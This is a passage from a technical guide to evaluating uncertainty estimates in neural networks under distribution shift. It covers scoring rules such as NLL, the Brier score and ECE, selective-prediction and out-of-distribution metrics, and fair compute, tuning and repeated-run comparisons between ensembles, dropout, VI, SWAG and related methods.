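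| IVON | as above, fitted by natural gradients | one | prior |
| Rank-1 VI | random vectors that rescale each layer's weights | one, or several to a limited extent | number of Gaussians in the mixture |
| Laplace | Gaussian shaped by the curvature of the loss | one | prior variance |
| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to weights visited late in training | one | learning rate while collecting weights |
| Deep ensemble | separate training runs from random starts | several, each as a point | number of networks |
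| MultiSWAG and other MultiX | samples from several separately trained single-mode approximations | several, each with its surroundings | number of runs, plus the setting of X |

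## Choosing the scores

A comparison reduces thousands of predictive distributions to a few scores, and the choice of score can decide which method wins. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on ensemble calibration, tested a method that calibrates each network before averaging their predictions. This method came second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on expected calibration error (ECE). A tester therefore needs to know what each score rewards and how a poor method can do well on it.

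### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number S(p, y) to a predictive distribution p once the true answer y is known. Suppose that lower numbers are better and that the answer really follows a distribution q. The rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than q itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[S(q, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[S(p, y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

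A score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. The standard account, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

For example, suppose a blurred photograph shows a frog with probability 0.7 and a toad with probability 0.3, and a network gives "frog" the probability p. Its expected squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest when the network reports the true probability, p = 0.7. If the tester instead awards the probability given to the true class, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the rule favours a network that is always certain.

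Accuracy is a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule. A network that gives "frog" a probability of 0.51 has the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, so accuracy alone cannot be used to detect overconfidence.

Gneiting and Raftery also warn that scores are directly comparable only when they are computed on the same set of cases. Even a proper score gets worse as corruption goes from mild to severe, partly because the images are harder. A tester should therefore compare methods on the same images, rather than compare one method's score at severity 5 with another's at severity 3.

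### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability given to the true answer:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Negative log-likelihood is strictly proper. The penalty is 0.11 when a model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. A useful reference point under shift is the score of a model that gives all C classes the same probability, which is log C, or 2.30 for ten classes. On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues report lower and upper quartiles of 0.58 and 2.36 for a single network (their table appears to have the two labels reversed). The network therefore scored worse than a uniform guess on at least a quarter of the versions.

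The weakness of NLL is that it has no upper limit. One input whose true class gets a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total, about as much as 130 inputs whose true class gets 0.9. A few mislabelled images can therefore determine which of two closely matched methods scores better. Ovadia and colleagues also caution that NLL can over-emphasise the tails of a distribution.

NLL also measures accuracy and uncertainty together. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy, rising above 0.95 when they compared each method at its best temperature. A method may have a better NLL simply because it makes fewer mistakes, so a comparison should report accuracy alongside NLL.

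### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(p(c \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\big)^2$$

Like the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the Brier score is strictly proper, but it runs only from 0 to 2, so no single input can dominate the average. However, it hardly changes when an already small probability for the true class gets smaller. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the Brier score is 1.960 and the NLL is 4.6. At 0.0001, the Brier score is 1.9996, while the NLL doubles to 9.2.

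Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of decisions. With a yes-or-no outcome, the relative harm of the two possible mistakes determines the probability q at which one should act. The Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, while NLL weights them by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. NLL is therefore the better choice if the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters, and the Brier score is better if it does not.

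Papers differ on whether they divide the Brier score by the number of classes. Gneiting and Raftery do not, whereas Ashukha and colleagues do. Ovadia and colleagues print a formula that includes the division, but they cannot have used it for their tables. Division would limit the score to 0.002 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Their ImageNet quartiles run from 0.50 to 0.94, and their CIFAR-10 values reach 0.75. Scores computed from the printed formula will be 1,000 times too small for comparison with the ImageNet table.

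The Brier score splits into parts that answer separate questions. Group the inputs that received the same forecast, and let group k have n_k inputs, forecast p_k and observed class frequencies o_k. With ō for the class frequencies in the whole test set,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\lVert p_k - o_k\rVert^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\lVert o_k - \bar o\rVert^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c \bar o_c (1 - \bar o_c)}_{\text{label uncertainty}}$$

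Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the forecasts separate inputs with different outcomes. Label uncertainty depends only on the test set and equals the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall class frequencies. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every strictly proper score can be split this way.

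Splitting the Brier score into its components can show why a method got worse. On the Criteo advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the rise in the score under shift came from reliability. However, networks seldom give two inputs exactly the same forecast, so the tester must group similar forecasts, which introduces the same errors as in ECE.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a tester sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence. In each bin B_m, the tester compares the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m), with the average confidence, conf(B_m):

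$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 shifted inputs. It answers 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 36 right, and it answers the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 28 right. Accuracy is 0.6 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.6 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.7 - 0.6| = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22$$

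Suppose a second model gives the same answers but always states a confidence of 0.64. Its ECE is 0 because 64 of the 100 answers are right. A third model gives the same answers but states 0.6 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. Its ECE is also 0, but unlike the second model's confidence, its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The table scores all three models. Here the outcome for NLL and the Brier score is whether the answer is right, and the Brier score uses a single squared difference per input. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, measures how well confidence ranks the answers, with ties broken at random. Lower is better for every score shown.

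| Stated confidence in the two groups | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.844 | 0.286 | 0.39 |
| 0.64 and 0.64 | 0 | 0.653 | 0.230 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.228 | 0.32 |

The strictly proper scores rank the third model first, but ECE does not. The first model's Brier score decomposes into a reliability of 0.058, a resolution of 0.002 and a label uncertainty of 0.230. The second and third models both eliminate the reliability error, but only the third preserves the resolution.

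ECE is not a proper scoring rule because it compares averages over groups of predictions, so a model can give easy and hard inputs the same probability without raising its ECE. On a finite test set, the true probabilities can even get a worse ECE than miscalibrated ones. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider yes-or-no outcomes whose true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster always says 0.5, the ECE shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. A forecaster who states each true probability almost never repeats a number, so if every distinct number forms its own group, each group holds one outcome, either 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. Even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5, and is therefore miscalibrated, gets a lower ECE than the one who states the true probabilities.

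For yes-or-no outcomes, Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement measure that splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary, adds up prediction minus outcome within each bin, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. In expectation, it equals the true miscalibration plus a constant that does not depend on the forecasts, so a constant forecast can no longer beat the true probabilities. It measures only calibration, so it cannot replace a score that also rewards resolution.

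### Errors from bins and small samples

Even when the tester wants to know about calibration, ECE is hard to measure. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 25 predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.8, the number of correct predictions will usually differ from 20 by chance, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.06. With 2,500 predictions in the bin, the gap falls to about 0.006. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling.

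Wide bins cause the opposite error. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. Both averages are 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every prediction's confidence is off by 0.08. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls this error "binning bias" and the chance error "statistical bias". Using more bins reduces binning bias but increases statistical bias.

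Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the total bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten real image networks and drew artificial test sets from these curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, so it works worst for the methods that a comparison is meant to identify. In a further simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

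Sample size matters when comparing scores on shifted data, because the test groups are often small. A rare species or a single hospital may supply only a few hundred examples. Even on a corrupted version of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, a difference of 0.01 in expected calibration error between two methods deserves little weight unless it persists when the tester resamples the images.

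In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, estimates of calibration error were consistently less biased with bins holding equal numbers of predictions than with bins of equal width. Networks are highly confident on most familiar images, so equal-width bins put nearly all predictions in the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues also propose using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they chose a recalibration method for each of ten networks, the choice based on this version matched the one based on the best available estimate of the true error for seven networks, compared with three for the usual ECE.

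The number of bins can also affect ECE in current language models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly put many answers in a different bin.

Better binning cannot remove the problem entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared form of ECE is reliable in finite samples without assumptions about the data. The definition of ECE is also discontinuous. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) demonstrates this with two inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A forecast of 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. Changing the forecasts to 0.49 and 0.51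 makes them slightly more informative, but the ECE without binning rises to 0.49.

The bias can also differ between models, as Ashukha and colleagues point out, so it may not cancel when a tester compares two methods. A useful check is to keep each method's confidences, simulate whether each prediction is correct using its confidence as the probability, and compute the ECE. If a method's real ECE is no higher than this simulated value, the method has no detectable miscalibration at that sample size.

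ECE in its usual form also measures calibration only for the largest predicted probability. A network may be well calibrated on its first choice but give poor probabilities to the other classes, which matters if a doctor wants to know how likely the second diagnosis is. NLL and the Brier score are both sensitive to errors in these other probabilities.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The absolute value in ECE hides the direction of the error. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also report a signed version:

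$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

A negative value means the network is mostly overconfident, and a positive value means it is mostly underconfident. In the example with 100 inputs, the value is −0.18 + 0.04 = −0.14. The sum simplifies to overall accuracy minus average confidence, here 0.64 − 0.78, so the choice of bins does not affect it. The sum is also easier to estimate than ECE because chance errors no longer add up.

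Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in signed ECE, so a network that is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the other half scores 0. Seligmann and colleagues report both ECE and signed ECE, although they found that cancellation was rarely a problem in practice because most of their models erred in one direction on nearly all predictions. For example, a single network had an ECE of 0.3162 and a signed ECE of −0.3162 on the worst group of online comments in CivilComments.

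Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately is more informative. In the example, overconfidence is 0.18 and underconfidence is 0.04. Their sum is ECE, and underconfidence minus overconfidence is signed ECE. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a family of calibration indices that also scores overconfident and underconfident bins separately.

An overconfident system acts on wrong answers, while an underconfident one sends correct answers to a person for checking. Seligmann and colleagues consider overconfidence worse in safety-critical uses, but a system that refers nearly everything to a person is of little use.

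Testers should report signed ECE on both shifted and unshifted data. Most networks become overconfident on shifted data, so a method that lowers confidence on every input will usually improve its ECE there without identifying which inputs are unfamiliar. Signed ECE on unshifted data can reveal this, because such a method will tend to be underconfident on the original images.

### Accuracy among the answers kept

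Ovadia and colleagues test selective prediction, in which a model abstains on the inputs where its confidence is lowest. They discard all predictions with confidence below a threshold τ and plot the accuracy of the rest against τ. A good method is accurate on the predictions it makes with high confidence.

A method can look good on this plot even if few of its predictions exceed the confidence threshold. If one network has 9,000 predictions above 0.9 and another has 500, their accuracies at that threshold are measured on quite different sets of inputs. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also plot the number of predictions above each threshold. Ashukha and colleagues replace the threshold with the fraction of inputs rejected, so that all methods are compared on the same number of inputs.

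The risk–coverage curve uses this idea. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To summarise the curve, sort the n inputs from most to least confident, and let e_i be 1 if the i-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The area under the curve is

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the k most confident answers, averaged over every k. A model gets a lower AURC, which is better, by being more accurate or by giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones. In the example with 100 inputs, the first model has an AURC of 0.39, higher than the 0.36 that a random order would give, because its more confident answers are wrong more often than its less confident ones.

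A few confident errors can strongly affect AURC. With 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident prediction adds about eleven times as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a case on CIFAR-10 in which a network trained with an option to abstain had better accuracy and a better confidence ranking than MC dropout, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of the abstaining network's 446 errors, on images that turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

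Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all n inputs instead of by the number accepted. With acc for accuracy, and AUROC_f for the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, it equals

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_f)\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1 - \mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{acc})^2$$

This score always improves when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. An error on the most confident prediction now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. Switching to this score changed the top three of 13 confidence-scoring methods on five of six datasets.

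AUROC_f on its own is a poor basis for comparing methods. Ashukha and colleagues object that each model makes different mistakes, so each is scored on a different detection problem. A model could even raise its AUROC_f by making more errors, provided its uncertainty on them was very high.

The software that computes AURC can also distort it. Networks often give many inputs a confidence of exactly 1 after rounding. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one implementation ranked these ties arbitrarily, which added considerable noise. Another implementation let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods with many ties at the top.

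All these areas depend only on the order of the inputs, so they do not measure calibration. This is a serious limitation under shift, because a deployed system has to fix its threshold in advance, usually on familiar data. If its confidence does not fall with its accuracy, it can have a good AURC on the shifted inputs and still accept most of its errors. A tester can check for this by choosing the threshold on unshifted data and reporting coverage and risk on the shifted set. AURC also counts every error equally, and *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that it can rank the less useful of two systems higher when some errors are worse than others.

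### Averaging and disagreement

When a method averages several networks, the disagreement among them provides further information. Suppose three networks give the true class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their NLLs are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.97. The averaged probability is 0.53, which has an NLL of 0.63.

Because −log is convex, the NLL of an averaged prediction is never worse than the average NLL of the members. The Brier score has the same property. ECE has no such guarantee, because averaging well-calibrated networks that disagree can make the result underconfident. Even under NLL or the Brier score, the average can be worse than the best member, but nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input.

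The entropy of a predictive distribution, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out it is. For M networks with predictions p_m and average p̄, it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The second part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, which is how much one would learn about the answer, on average, from knowing which network to trust. In the example, the total entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The three networks' entropies are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.44. The remaining 0.25 is the mutual information, which measures their disagreement. If all three networks had given 0.53, the total would still be 0.69, but the mutual information would be 0.

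Researchers commonly interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe. This would make mutual information a good signal of unfamiliar inputs, since it should stay low for a scrawled digit if every network gives the same uncertain prediction. However, mutual information only measures disagreement between members, so it is always 0 for a single network and close to 0 for an ensemble whose members are nearly identical, however unfamiliar the input.

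*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Wimmer and colleagues showing that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. With two classes, mutual information is 0.19 nats if the members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 0.69 nats if half the members are certain of one class and half of the other. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become nearly useless when outcomes are substantially random. Mutual information is therefore best reported as disagreement between members and judged by whether it helps to find errors or unfamiliar inputs.

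### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For inputs of unknown classes, which have no right answer to score, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given an uncertainty score u, such as the entropy or the mutual information, it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(u(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > u(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

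Ties count as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Ashukha and colleagues consider this use of AUROC fair across models because all models are tested on the same inputs with the same labels, "familiar" or "unfamiliar", whereas in error detection the labels differ between models.

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts this as an advantage, but it means that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each correct one when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it will catch 95 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

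AUROC also doesn't show where to put the threshold. If every familiar input had an entropy of 0.500 and every unfamiliar one 0.501, AUROC would be perfect, but a threshold between them would fail if the entropies changed slightly. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes a measure that penalises such poor separation.

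A detector can score a high AUROC because the test is easy. Inputs from a different dataset are usually easier to detect than unfamiliar groups within the same dataset, as *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) notes for medical records. A detector that separates photographs of animals from images of house numbers may still miss an animal species absent from its training data, so a comparison should include both kinds of test and report their scores separately.

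## Fair budgets, tuning and shared baseline code

A method can come first in a comparison because it used more computation, had better-chosen settings, or happened to do well in its only training run. Testers have to rule out these explanations before crediting its way of estimating uncertainty.

### Computation and storage

Ovadia and colleagues list the computation and storage that each of their methods needs. In the table below, m is either the computation needed to run one full network once or the storage for its weights, d is the same quantity for the last layer alone, and k is the number of samples or ensemble members. The two right-hand columns show the values for k = 5.

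| Method | Computation per input | Storage | Computation, k = 5 | Storage, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | m | m | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Temperature scaling | m | m | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Dropout, last layer only | m + d(k − 1) | m | 1 pass, plus 4 through the last layer | 1 network |
| VI, last layer only | m + d(k − 1) | m + d | 1 pass, plus 4 through the last layer | 1 network and a second last layer |
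| MC dropout | mk | m | 5 passes | 1 network |
| VI | mk | 2m | 5 passes | 2 networks |
| Deep ensemble | mk | mk | 5 passes | 5 networks |

Temperature scaling also needs one run over the validation data to fit T, but this happens before deployment. Ovadia and colleagues assume that drawing random weights or masks takes no compute, and that one can recreate them from a random seed instead of storing them.

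With five samples each, dropout, VI and a deep ensemble all need five forward passes, so the ensemble is no slower at test time, but it needs more storage. For a network with 25 million weights, the ensemble stores 125 million numbers, compared with about 50 million for VI and 25 million for dropout.

SWAG, which is not in the table, can need more storage than an ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues stored 20 deviation vectors plus the mean and the variances. That is 22 numbers per weight, more than four times the storage of a five-member ensemble. A user can reduce this to five networks by drawing five sets of weights once, saving them and deleting the Gaussian.

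Ovadia and colleagues used different values of k for different methods. Their ensembles always had ten members, but dropout and VI averaged 300 samples on MNIST, 128 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on newsgroup text. Dropout therefore used almost 13 times as many forward passes as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but half as many on newsgroup text. If the ensemble does better on CIFAR-10, extra computation at test time cannot be the reason, but extra training could be.

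### Which budget to hold equal

Two methods can use the same amount of compute at test time but very different amounts in training. A five-member ensemble takes five training runs, while dropout and VI take one, often longer, run. Ashukha and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) with dropout and 300 without it. They added 100 epochs to an ordinary run of 300 for VI.

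If the methods must use equal training compute, a single dropout network is the wrong baseline for an ensemble of five networks. A fairer baseline would be five dropout networks pooled, or one network trained for longer. The comparison then shows whether five independent training runs are a good use of that compute.

A third condition is equal parameter count, which tests whether an ensemble does well only because it is a bigger model. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in every layer of the single network and the dropout network. Under medium to strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, because each layer's weights connect the filters of two neighbouring layers. Each wider network therefore has about as many weights as an ensemble of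 four networks, rather than the ten used in the study. Since most of an ensemble's gain had appeared by five members, this is still fairly strong evidence that size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

The right condition depends on which resource is scarce. Storage may be the limit on a phone, while the number of forward passes may be the limit for a service that answers millions of requests. A hospital that retrains a model once a year and runs it on a few hundred scans a day may care about neither. A comparison for general readers should report how much of all three resources each method uses, next to its scores, so that readers can apply their own limits.

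### Likelihood at each method's best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison at equal test-time compute. They used four image architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For a reliable baseline, they trained 128 independent networks for each combination of architecture and CIFAR dataset, 1,024 in all, and 50 for ImageNet. They compared these ensembles with dropout, VI, a Laplace approximation, SWAG and three methods that save copies of the weights during one long training run. All methods used the same weight decay, and so had the same implied prior.

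Ashukha and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only after temperature scaling, because training leaves every network with an implicit temperature that is usually poor. If method A beats method B before scaling but loses after it, the first result reflected B's poor temperature, which a user would have corrected in minutes. They therefore report the calibrated log-likelihood, which is each method's log-likelihood at its best temperature.

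Temperature scaling changed the methods' rankings. Dropout, VI and Laplace looked better than a single network on CIFAR-10 at the default temperature. After scaling, the single network came close to all of them on every architecture except VGG, an older design without skip connections. On CIFAR-100, scaling moved deep ensembles into first place on two of the four architectures. On ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a different random crop raised accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood before scaling. After scaling, the ensemble with random crops was better than the one without.

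CIFAR has only a training set and a test set, so it has no separate set for fitting the temperature. If some training images are held back for this, the resulting networks are not comparable with those trained on the full set. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly in half, fitted the temperature on one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

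If a tester splits a corrupted test set in the same way, each method gets a temperature fitted to labelled corrupted images, which a deployed system would not have. The score then measures how good the method could be if labels from the new distribution were available. To test unforeseen shift, the tester should fit the temperature on unshifted data and leave it unchanged for the corrupted images.

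### The deep ensemble equivalent

A difference of 0.02 in log-likelihood means little on its own, since its importance varies with the dataset and the architecture. Ashukha and colleagues translate such differences into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of method m with k samples is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k) \,\}$$

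CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, averaged over repeated runs. The ensemble's score is interpolated linearly between whole numbers of networks, so the DEE can be a fraction. On CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, for example, the negative CLL was 0.125 for a single network, 0.105 for ten SWAG samples and 0.095 for ten independent networks. The ten SWAG samples had a DEE of 2.5, so they did about as well as two or three independent networks.

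The table gives the DEE with 100 samples on CIFAR, as a range over architectures and both datasets, and with 50 samples on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR, 100 samples | ImageNet, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout (two architectures) | 1.1 to 1.5 | – |
| Laplace | at most 1.6 | 1.0 |
| VI | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 6.0 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembles | 2.9 to 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 4.1 to 28.2 | – |
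| Snapshot ensembles | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |

The last three methods save weights during a single run. Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise the learning rate and lower it again, saving the weights at the end of each cycle. Cyclical Langevin sampling does much the same but adds noise to the updates and saves three copies per cycle. Fast geometric ensembles use very short cycles and so stay near one solution.

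Dropout with one hundred forward passes did no better than two independent networks would have, and neither did Laplace. The methods that move between distant solutions gained most from extra samples. This is consistent with the distinction between single-mode and multi-mode methods, although the experiment did not isolate that distinction as the cause.

The ranking changes when training is the main constraint. SWAG matched the quality of a deep ensemble of two to six networks with one training run, which makes it a good option for someone who can run many forward passes. Ashukha and colleagues found that, on CIFAR, the three weight-saving methods needed on average two to five times fewer training epochs than a deep ensemble of the same quality, but up to 25 times as much computation at test time.

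That saving did not occur in every case. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, 100 snapshots took 4,000 epochs and matched about 34 independently trained networks, which would have taken about 13,500 epochs. On CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer residual network, the same 4,000 epochs matched only 6.2 independent networks, while training seven would have taken just 2,100 epochs.

DEE also depends on the quality of the reference ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, about 70 snapshots did as well as 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough. A weak reference makes every other method look better, so a DEE of 5 in one paper may not represent the same performance as a DEE of 5 in another.

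Their ImageNet results suggest that a comparison allowing a method 50 forward passes should also include a single ordinary network whose predictions are averaged over 50 random crops of each picture. Such a network reached a negative calibrated log-likelihood of 0.805, the same as ten independent networks that each saw the central crop. With random crops, VI also scored 0.805 and Laplace 0.809, so sampling weights did not improve on the crops alone.

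All these results measure how much independent training improves probabilities on unshifted test images. A method's DEE could be higher or lower on corrupted images or images from a new hospital. Ashukha and colleagues also took most settings from the original papers and did not retune them for each number of samples, so careful tuning might raise some of the low DEE values.

### Tuning

Each method should get a comparable search over its settings, with the same validation data and objective. For a test of unforeseen shift, the validation data should be unshifted, although settings chosen this way can fail under severe shift, as happens in some regression tests.

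The tuning objective should be a proper score such as NLL. Ovadia and colleagues chose log-likelihood over accuracy for this reason. In Ashukha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with the 110-layer network, averaging 100 Laplace samples gave 4.78% error, against 4.69% for a single network. A tester who chose the Gaussian's width by accuracy would therefore tend to shrink it towards zero, which would make the Laplace method nearly identical to a single network.

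Published comparisons do not always follow this rule. Ovadia and colleagues themselves ran 100 random trials for an additional Gaussian process method and kept the settings with the best validation accuracy. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, used AUROC, which does not measure calibration, to tune networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs.

Sharing settings between methods can also favour one of them. For the Criteo advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues chose the layer sizes that gave a single network the best likelihood and used them for every method, tuning only the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate separately. The other methods therefore ran on an architecture selected for the single network, which may partly explain why VI did so badly there.

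Deep ensembles can reuse a single network's settings, an advantage that tables of training compute leave out. Ashukha and colleagues trained every ensemble member with the single network's settings, so the ensemble needed no separate search. VI and SWAG each have settings that a single network lacks. In the retinal task, Nado and colleagues ran a wide search of 50 trials, then a narrower search of 50 around the best values. If each trial takes about as much compute as a training run, a search plus one final network takes 101 runs, and a search plus five networks takes 105. An ensemble's fivefold training compute therefore matters much more to someone who retrains a finished model every week than to someone developing a new one.

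### Repeated runs

Two runs of the same method score differently because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Ashukha and colleagues report this spread, so readers can tell which differences between methods exceed it. On CIFAR-10 with the 110-layer network, the negative calibrated log-likelihood was 0.150 ± 0.003 for a single network, 0.153 ± 0.005 for ten Laplace samples and 0.112 ± 0.002 for ten independent networks. With only one run of each, Laplace could easily have scored better than the single network, but the ensemble would very probably still have scored best.

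The spread can be far larger in regression with little data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured it on six regression datasets with nine training-set sizes from 10 to 2,000. For each size, they drew 50 training sets, trained every method on each and scored it on a fixed test set using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is a proper score for predicted distributions and is lower when more of the probability lies near the true value. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

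They then asked how well one run estimated the average of all 50. The table shows a single run's typical error, as a percentage of that average, and its chance of falling within 10% of the average. Each row uses the training size at which that method was least stable.

| Dataset | Method | Training size | Typical error | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | single network | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
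| | ensemble of five | 500 | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| | MC dropout | 10 | 9.7% | 72.1% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 10 | 9.3% | 68.2% |
| Seoul Bike (bicycle hire) | single network | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| | ensemble of five | 100 | 91.4% | 16.4% |
| | MC dropout | 30 | 16.7% | 65.8% |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 30 | 18.6% | 55.7% |

Scores for single networks and ensembles on these datasets were least stable at intermediate numbers of examples, although more data usually makes a score more stable. On Kin8nm, instability peaked at 500 examples whether Zhan and colleagues used 20, 30 or 50 repeats, so the peak is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

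The likely cause is the training loss. These networks predict a mean μ and a variance σ² and minimise the negative log-likelihood, whose slope with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{y - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

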